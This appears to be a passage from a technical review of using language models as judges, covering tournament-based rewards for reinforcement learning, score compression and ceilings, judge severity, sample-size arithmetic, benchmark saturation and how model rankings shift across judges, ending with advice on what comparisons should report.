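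Training with the new reward produced answers that met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria than training with ordinary GRPO did, averaged over four data sets. On hard criteria in two of the sets, the gain was 2.8 to 5.6 points. Each method had only one training run, so chance may explain part of the gain. The new reward also changed how much each criterion counted in answers that had not tied, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of breaking ties.

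Zhang and colleagues replaced scores with a tournament. The policy generates one answer without random sampling, and the judge compares every other answer in the group with it to produce a rough order. The judge then compares the answers in knockout rounds, starting with the strongest against the weakest. For eight answers, this takes 14 comparisons instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair. The final ranks become equally spaced rewards, from 1 for first place to 0 for last.

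| Test | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO with separate scores | Tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning, win rate against a baseline | 16.4% | 16.4% | 41.8% |
| Research reports, win rate against a baseline | 16.7% | 25.2% | 64.3% |
| Research reports, share of valid answers | 32% | 17% | 99% |
| Writing, average score | 72.2 | 73.6 | 80.3 |

The improvements are large, but they combine the effects of better information and finer distinctions. The tournament judge also saw the reasoning and tool use behind each answer, while the judge that gave separate scores saw only the final answer. A comparison of tournament designs keeps the judge's information the same. When the judge only compared each answer with the first one, the win rate on travel planning was 27.8%. Adding knockout rounds raised it to 32.5%, close to the 32.9% from comparing every pair. A more precise ranking probably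 explains this smaller gain, although the knockout rounds also doubled the number of comparisons.

Ranking removes ties whether or not the answers differ in quality. With eight answers, the advantages always run in equal steps from +1.53 to −1.53, even if all eight are equally good and chance decided every match. Zhang and colleagues reduce one source of these false differences by judging each pair in both orders. *ArenaFlow* (2026), which builds on this method, keeps the rank-based rewards, so a group of near-identical answers still affects the policy as strongly as a group that ranges from poor to excellent.

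## Compressed scores in comparing models

People usually compare two models by averaging a judge's scores over many prompts. Random errors on individual answers then largely cancel, so a judge that is poor at picking the best of four answers may still rank models correctly. Uniform compression never changes which model has the higher expected average, but it can make the gap too small to detect. A ceiling on the scores can reverse the order.

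*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* allows that a judge's overall correlation with reference scores may be an adequate check for comparing models. But if both models answer the same prompts, the gap between their average scores depends on differences between answers to the same prompt. The overall correlation can largely fail to reflect those differences, as it can in best-of-n selection.

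### When severity cancels

If a judge scores everything half a point too low, both models' averages fall by 0.5 and the gap between them stays the same, as long as no scores are cut off at the bottom of the scale. If different judges score the two models, the gap also includes the difference in the judges' severity.

In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models answer MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions scored from 1 to 10, and then judge all the answers. Gemini 3 Flash gave Llama 3.3 70B an average of 8.58, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave GPT-5.2 an average of 8.49. Comparing only those two averages would rank Llama higher, but all five judges gave GPT-5.2 a higher average than Llama.

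A new version of the same judge can cause the same problem, as it did when the essay scores fell between two versions of Claude Sonnet. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, found a similar drop on MT-Bench, where Sonnet 4.5 gave ten models' answers an average of 8.33 and Sonnet 4.6 gave the same answers 7.64. Averages also can't be compared when the models answered different questions, because one model may have had harder ones.

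Scores being compared must also use the same scale. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini score its own answers to the 500 Arena-Hard prompts on 13 numerical ranges. Converted to a 0–100 scale, the average score was 97.4 on the 0–5 range, 93.3 on the 0–10 range, and 88.3 on the 0.3–0.7 range.

The scores the judge gives most often explain some of these shifts. Across six benchmarks, GPT-5-mini gave the maximum in 78.9% of its evaluations on a scale from 0 to 5. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, it gave a 7.0 in 58.5% of them, which converts to only 80 out of 100. Telling it to give the maximum to any fully correct or excellent answer reduced the share of scores more than 10 points from their equivalents on the 0 to 5 scale. That share fell from 64.8% to 3.2% on mathematics questions, but only from 97.1% to 71.6% on Arena-Hard, where questions have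 no single correct answer.

Even when one judge scores both models, its severity cancels out of the comparison only if it is the same for both. Otherwise, it can change their ranking. On MT-Bench, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each scored Qwen 2.5 7B more than a point below the five-judge average, but GPT-5.2 scored Claude 0.71 below that average and Claude scored GPT-5.2 only 0.23 below it.

### How many answers a comparison needs

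Suppose two models differ by 0.2 points in true average quality. The quality of each model's answers has a standard deviation of 1, and the judge adds random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The two models answer separate random samples of prompts. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% significance level, the number of answers needed from each model is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.842)² × variance of the scores / gap²

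The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.842 from the 80% chance of detection. The variance is 1² + 0.5², or 1.25. The table compares this judge with two that shrink quality differences to 0.3 of their size.

| Judge | Gap in scores | Variance | Answers per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 0.20 | 1.25 | 491 |
| Shrinks quality but not noise | 0.06 | 0.34 | 1,483 |
| Shrinks quality and noise alike | 0.06 | 0.11 | 491 |

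As in ranking two answers, compression costs nothing if the noise shrinks too, but otherwise the comparison needs three times as many answers.

Giving both models the same prompts reduces the number of prompts needed, because differences in difficulty between prompts cancel. If prompts account for three quarters of the variance in quality, the judge without compression needs 197 prompts, and the judge that shrinks differences in quality but not noise needs 1,189. Compression now multiplies the requirement by about six, because noise makes up more of the variance that remains.

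Coarse scores can still separate two models if the judge grades enough answers. Suppose a judge gives only 4s and 5s, and gives a 5 to 60% of one model's answers and 65% of the other's. The averages are 4.60 and 4.65, and about 1,470 answers per model would be enough to detect the difference, even though many pairs of answers tie. If the judge gives every answer a 4, the scores can't separate the models, however many answers it grades.

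### Ceilings among strong models

A ceiling distorts comparisons between strong models more than comparisons between weak ones. If the scale of the judge without compression from the last example ends at 5, any answer it would have placed higher gets a 5. The table shows three pairs of models, each 0.2 points apart in true quality. An average quality above 5 means that the typical answer is better than the top score indicates.

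| True average quality | Share of answers scored 5 | Gap in scores | Answers per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 and 2.2 | Under 1% | 0.20 | 491 |
| 5.0 and 5.2 | 50% and 57% | 0.09 | About 700 |
| 6.0 and 6.2 | 81% and 86% | 0.03 | About 1,320 |

The gap shrinks by more than 80% between the first pair and the last. The number of answers needed rises less steeply, because scores near the maximum also vary less. GPT-5-mini's 78.9% share of maximum scores is close to the share in the last row.

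In these examples the better model keeps the higher average because both models' answers are equally spread out. A ceiling can reverse the order when one model is more consistent. Suppose one model's answers all have a quality of 5, while half of another model's answers have a quality of 4 and the other half 7. The second model is better on average, at 5.5 against 5.0. On a scale that ends at 5, its average score is 4.5 and the consistent model's is 5.0. A user who only needs every answer to be good enough might agree with that ranking, but a user who values the best answers would choose the wrong model by relying on it.

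### Benchmarks whose scores bunch at the top

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) defines saturation as a reduced ability to distinguish between the models of interest, and warns that a high average alone does not establish it. *Preserving What Matters* (Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why. A judge scored five models' summaries of research papers, government reports and patents from 1 to 10. The models' overall averages for each collection were within 0.41 points of one another, and every average for avoiding hallucination was at least 9.97.

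They then checked summaries of 445 contracts in more detail by listing the attributes of people, organisations and other entities in each contract and counting how many the summary kept. The eight models kept between 14% and 46% of the attributes, while the judge's completeness scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged only from 0.71 to 0.89. Despite the judge's narrower range, the two measures ranked the models almost identically. GPT-4.1-mini came first and GPT-4o last on both, and the only reversal was between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1.

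The hallucination scores were less informative because every model's average rounded to 1.00. In a check of individual facts, between 0% and about 5% were unfaithful to the contract, depending on the model. Hallucination was rare, but the overall scores did not reflect these differences between models. Fahimi and colleagues had no human preferences to confirm which ranking was right.

Scores sometimes cluster near the top of the scale because nearly everything in the sample is good. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) compared scores for reference translations and summaries, which should be nearly perfect, with scores for real system outputs. Every judge tested scored the real outputs lower on average and with a wider spread. In other cases, the judge causes the clustering. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) had several judges score the same solutions to research-level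 mathematics problems. Two GPT-OSS models used much of the scale from 1 to 10, while two Qwen3 models gave mostly scores near 10.

The CyclicJudge results show how a second judge can help distinguish these explanations. Gemini 3 Flash gave the three strongest models averages between 9.62 and 9.88 on MT-Bench, which looks like a ceiling effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same models averages around 8.5, which left room for higher scores, but these averages were still within 0.19 points of one another. The three models may therefore be close in quality on these questions.

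A statistical measure of saturation divides the gap between the best model and the k-th best by its standard error. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) extends such a measure to seven writing benchmarks, with k equal to 5. In its simplest form, with averages s₁ and sₖ on a scale from 0 to 1 and n test items, it is:

normalised range = (s₁ − sₖ) / √( (s₁(1 − s₁) + sₖ(1 − sₖ)) / n )

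The terms s(1 − s) are the variances of right-or-wrong results. Graded scores with the same average vary less, so the formula overstates their error and makes a benchmark look more saturated than it is. For averages of 9.4 and 9.0 out of 10 on 1,000 items, the formula puts the gap at 3.3 standard errors. If each model's scores had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the gap would be about 18 standard errors.

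### When rankings change with the judge

The five judges in *CyclicJudge* also scored MindEval, a set of 50 simulated mental health conversations, on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives each judge's lowest and highest model averages, and the model each judge ranked first after scoring all the answers.

| Judge | MT-Bench averages | First on MT-Bench | MindEval averages | First on MindEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
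| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.87–8.02 | Gemini | 3.26–4.04 | GPT-5.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.39–9.06 | Claude | 3.38–4.67 | Claude |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.09–8.67 | GPT-5.2 | 2.32–4.05 | Claude |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.16–9.88 | Gemini | 1.69–4.72 | Claude |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.99–8.68 | Gemini | 1.74–4.84 | Claude |

On MindEval, Llama's averages spanned less than half as many points as Claude's, but both judges ranked all five models in the same order, as did GPT-5.2 and Gemini, so compression did not harm the ranking there. On MT-Bench, Qwen's averages spanned only 0.15 points, no wider than the margin of error on most of them. Its ranking was still poor with ten answers per question, correlating at .30 with the ranking from the average of all five judges.

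Scoring more answers does not correct a judge's preferences. In simulations on MT-Bench, a single randomly chosen judge and the five-judge average ranked different models first about half of the time, no matter how many answers the judge scored. With five calls per question, rotating the judges reduced this disagreement from 51% to 20%. However, the five-judge average is only a convenient reference and includes any bias that the judges share.

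*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) used human votes as the reference instead. Five judges compared pairs of answers from nine models in 4,000 Chatbot Arena contests, where users had already voted for one of the two answers. The table gives Kendall's tau between each judge's ranking of the models and the voters' ranking. The last column covers 23 pairs of models in which voters preferred one model at least 60% of the time, and counts the pairs where samples of up to 100 verdicts did not reliably favour that model.

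| Judge | Tau | Kappa on single contests | Ties | Unreliable pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | .89 | .30 | 14.9% | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | .89 | .27 | 17.5% | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | .67 | .22 | 13.3% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | .67 | .20 | 11.6% | 8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | .17 | .05 | 22.1% | 16 |

Haiku and Flash-Lite often disagreed with individual voters but ranked the models almost as the voters did. Their kappas were low partly because Han and Kim left out contests that voters had declared a tie, so every tie the judges declared counted as a disagreement. On 22 of the 23 pairs, these two judges needed only 25 verdicts to favour the voters' choice reliably, whereas it took at least 50 human votes on eight pairs.

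Opus had the fewest ties but did not produce the best ranking, so low resolution does not explain these differences. The judges apparently favored different qualities from the voters. That does not make Opus a worse judge of quality, because voters may prefer an answer that an expert would reject.

Ayyagari tested how precisely such rankings separate neighbouring models. Four judges compared ten models' answers with a fixed baseline on Arena-Hard and on AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 prompts. Each judge repeated its verdicts ten times at temperature zero, though one did not complete AlpacaEval. Ayyagari then resampled the prompts and counted two neighbours as inseparable if the higher-ranked model stayed ahead in fewer than 95% of the samples. Of the nine neighbouring pairs, six or seven were inseparable on Arena-Hard and two to four on AlpacaEval, depending on the judge.

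Nearly all of this uncertainty came from the limited number of prompts. Removing the variation between repeated verdicts would have made at most one more pair separable. Each judge kept the same model in first place across all ten repetitions. Changing the judge had a larger effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the two Sonnet judges ordered 18% to 29% of the model pairs differently on Arena-Hard. Some of that disagreement may come from the roughly 13% of answers that a length limit had cut off. On AlpacaEval, where few answers were cut off, the rankings from different judges had taus of .87 to .96.

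In other studies, the stability of model rankings across judges varied widely. In *LLMEval-Fair* (2025), three judges scored the same 1,300 samples and their model rankings correlated at .847 or higher. In *ProactBench* (2026), three judges agreed only moderately on individual labels, with kappas of .35 to .46, but their rankings correlated at .64 to .89. On part of the test, one judge swapped two mid-ranking models but kept the same top model. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which covers marketing ideas, found that changing the judge often reordered the models and that correlations with human rankings were typically .35 or lower.

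This range probably depends partly on how close the models are. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found about 200% more inconsistency when the answers were closer in quality. The lack of a common standard may explain another part of the range, since people also disagree about what makes a marketing idea creative.

### What a comparison should report

A histogram of each model's scores shows problems that an average hides. An average of 4.5 out of 5 can come from equal numbers of 4s and 5s, or from a model that usually gets a 5 but gets a 1 on one prompt in eight. The share of answers at the top score shows how much room the judge had to distinguish the models. If most answers from both models are at the top, a small gap between their averages is weak evidence that the models are equally good.

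The tie rate should count ties between the two models' answers to the same prompt. A high rate means the result depends on the few prompts where the scores differ. Having the judge score a few answers of known quality can help show whether it is causing the ties.

A comparison of two models should report an interval for the difference between them, not only for each model's average. With the 197 shared prompts from the earlier example, each average has a 95% interval of about ±0.16, so two models 0.2 points apart have overlapping intervals. The difference has an interval of ±0.14, which excludes zero. Ayyagari recommends resampling the prompts for both models together and treating models adjacent in the ranking as tied if the interval for their difference includes zero. That study also recommends at least five repetitions per judge and results from judges in two model families. *LLM Judges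 as Raters* could not show that severity changes the ranking of judges, but it also recommends intervals on leaderboard positions. The regression framework by Dubois and colleagues can also provide intervals for the difference between models.

Readers also need the judge's exact version, its prompt and its scale to know which other results are comparable. Even then, they may be unable to repeat the comparison because the judge is no longer available. Ayyagari had planned to include an older version of Gemini Pro, but the provider withdrew it during the study. Publishing the models' answers with the individual scores lets others rescore the answers with a judge that is still available.
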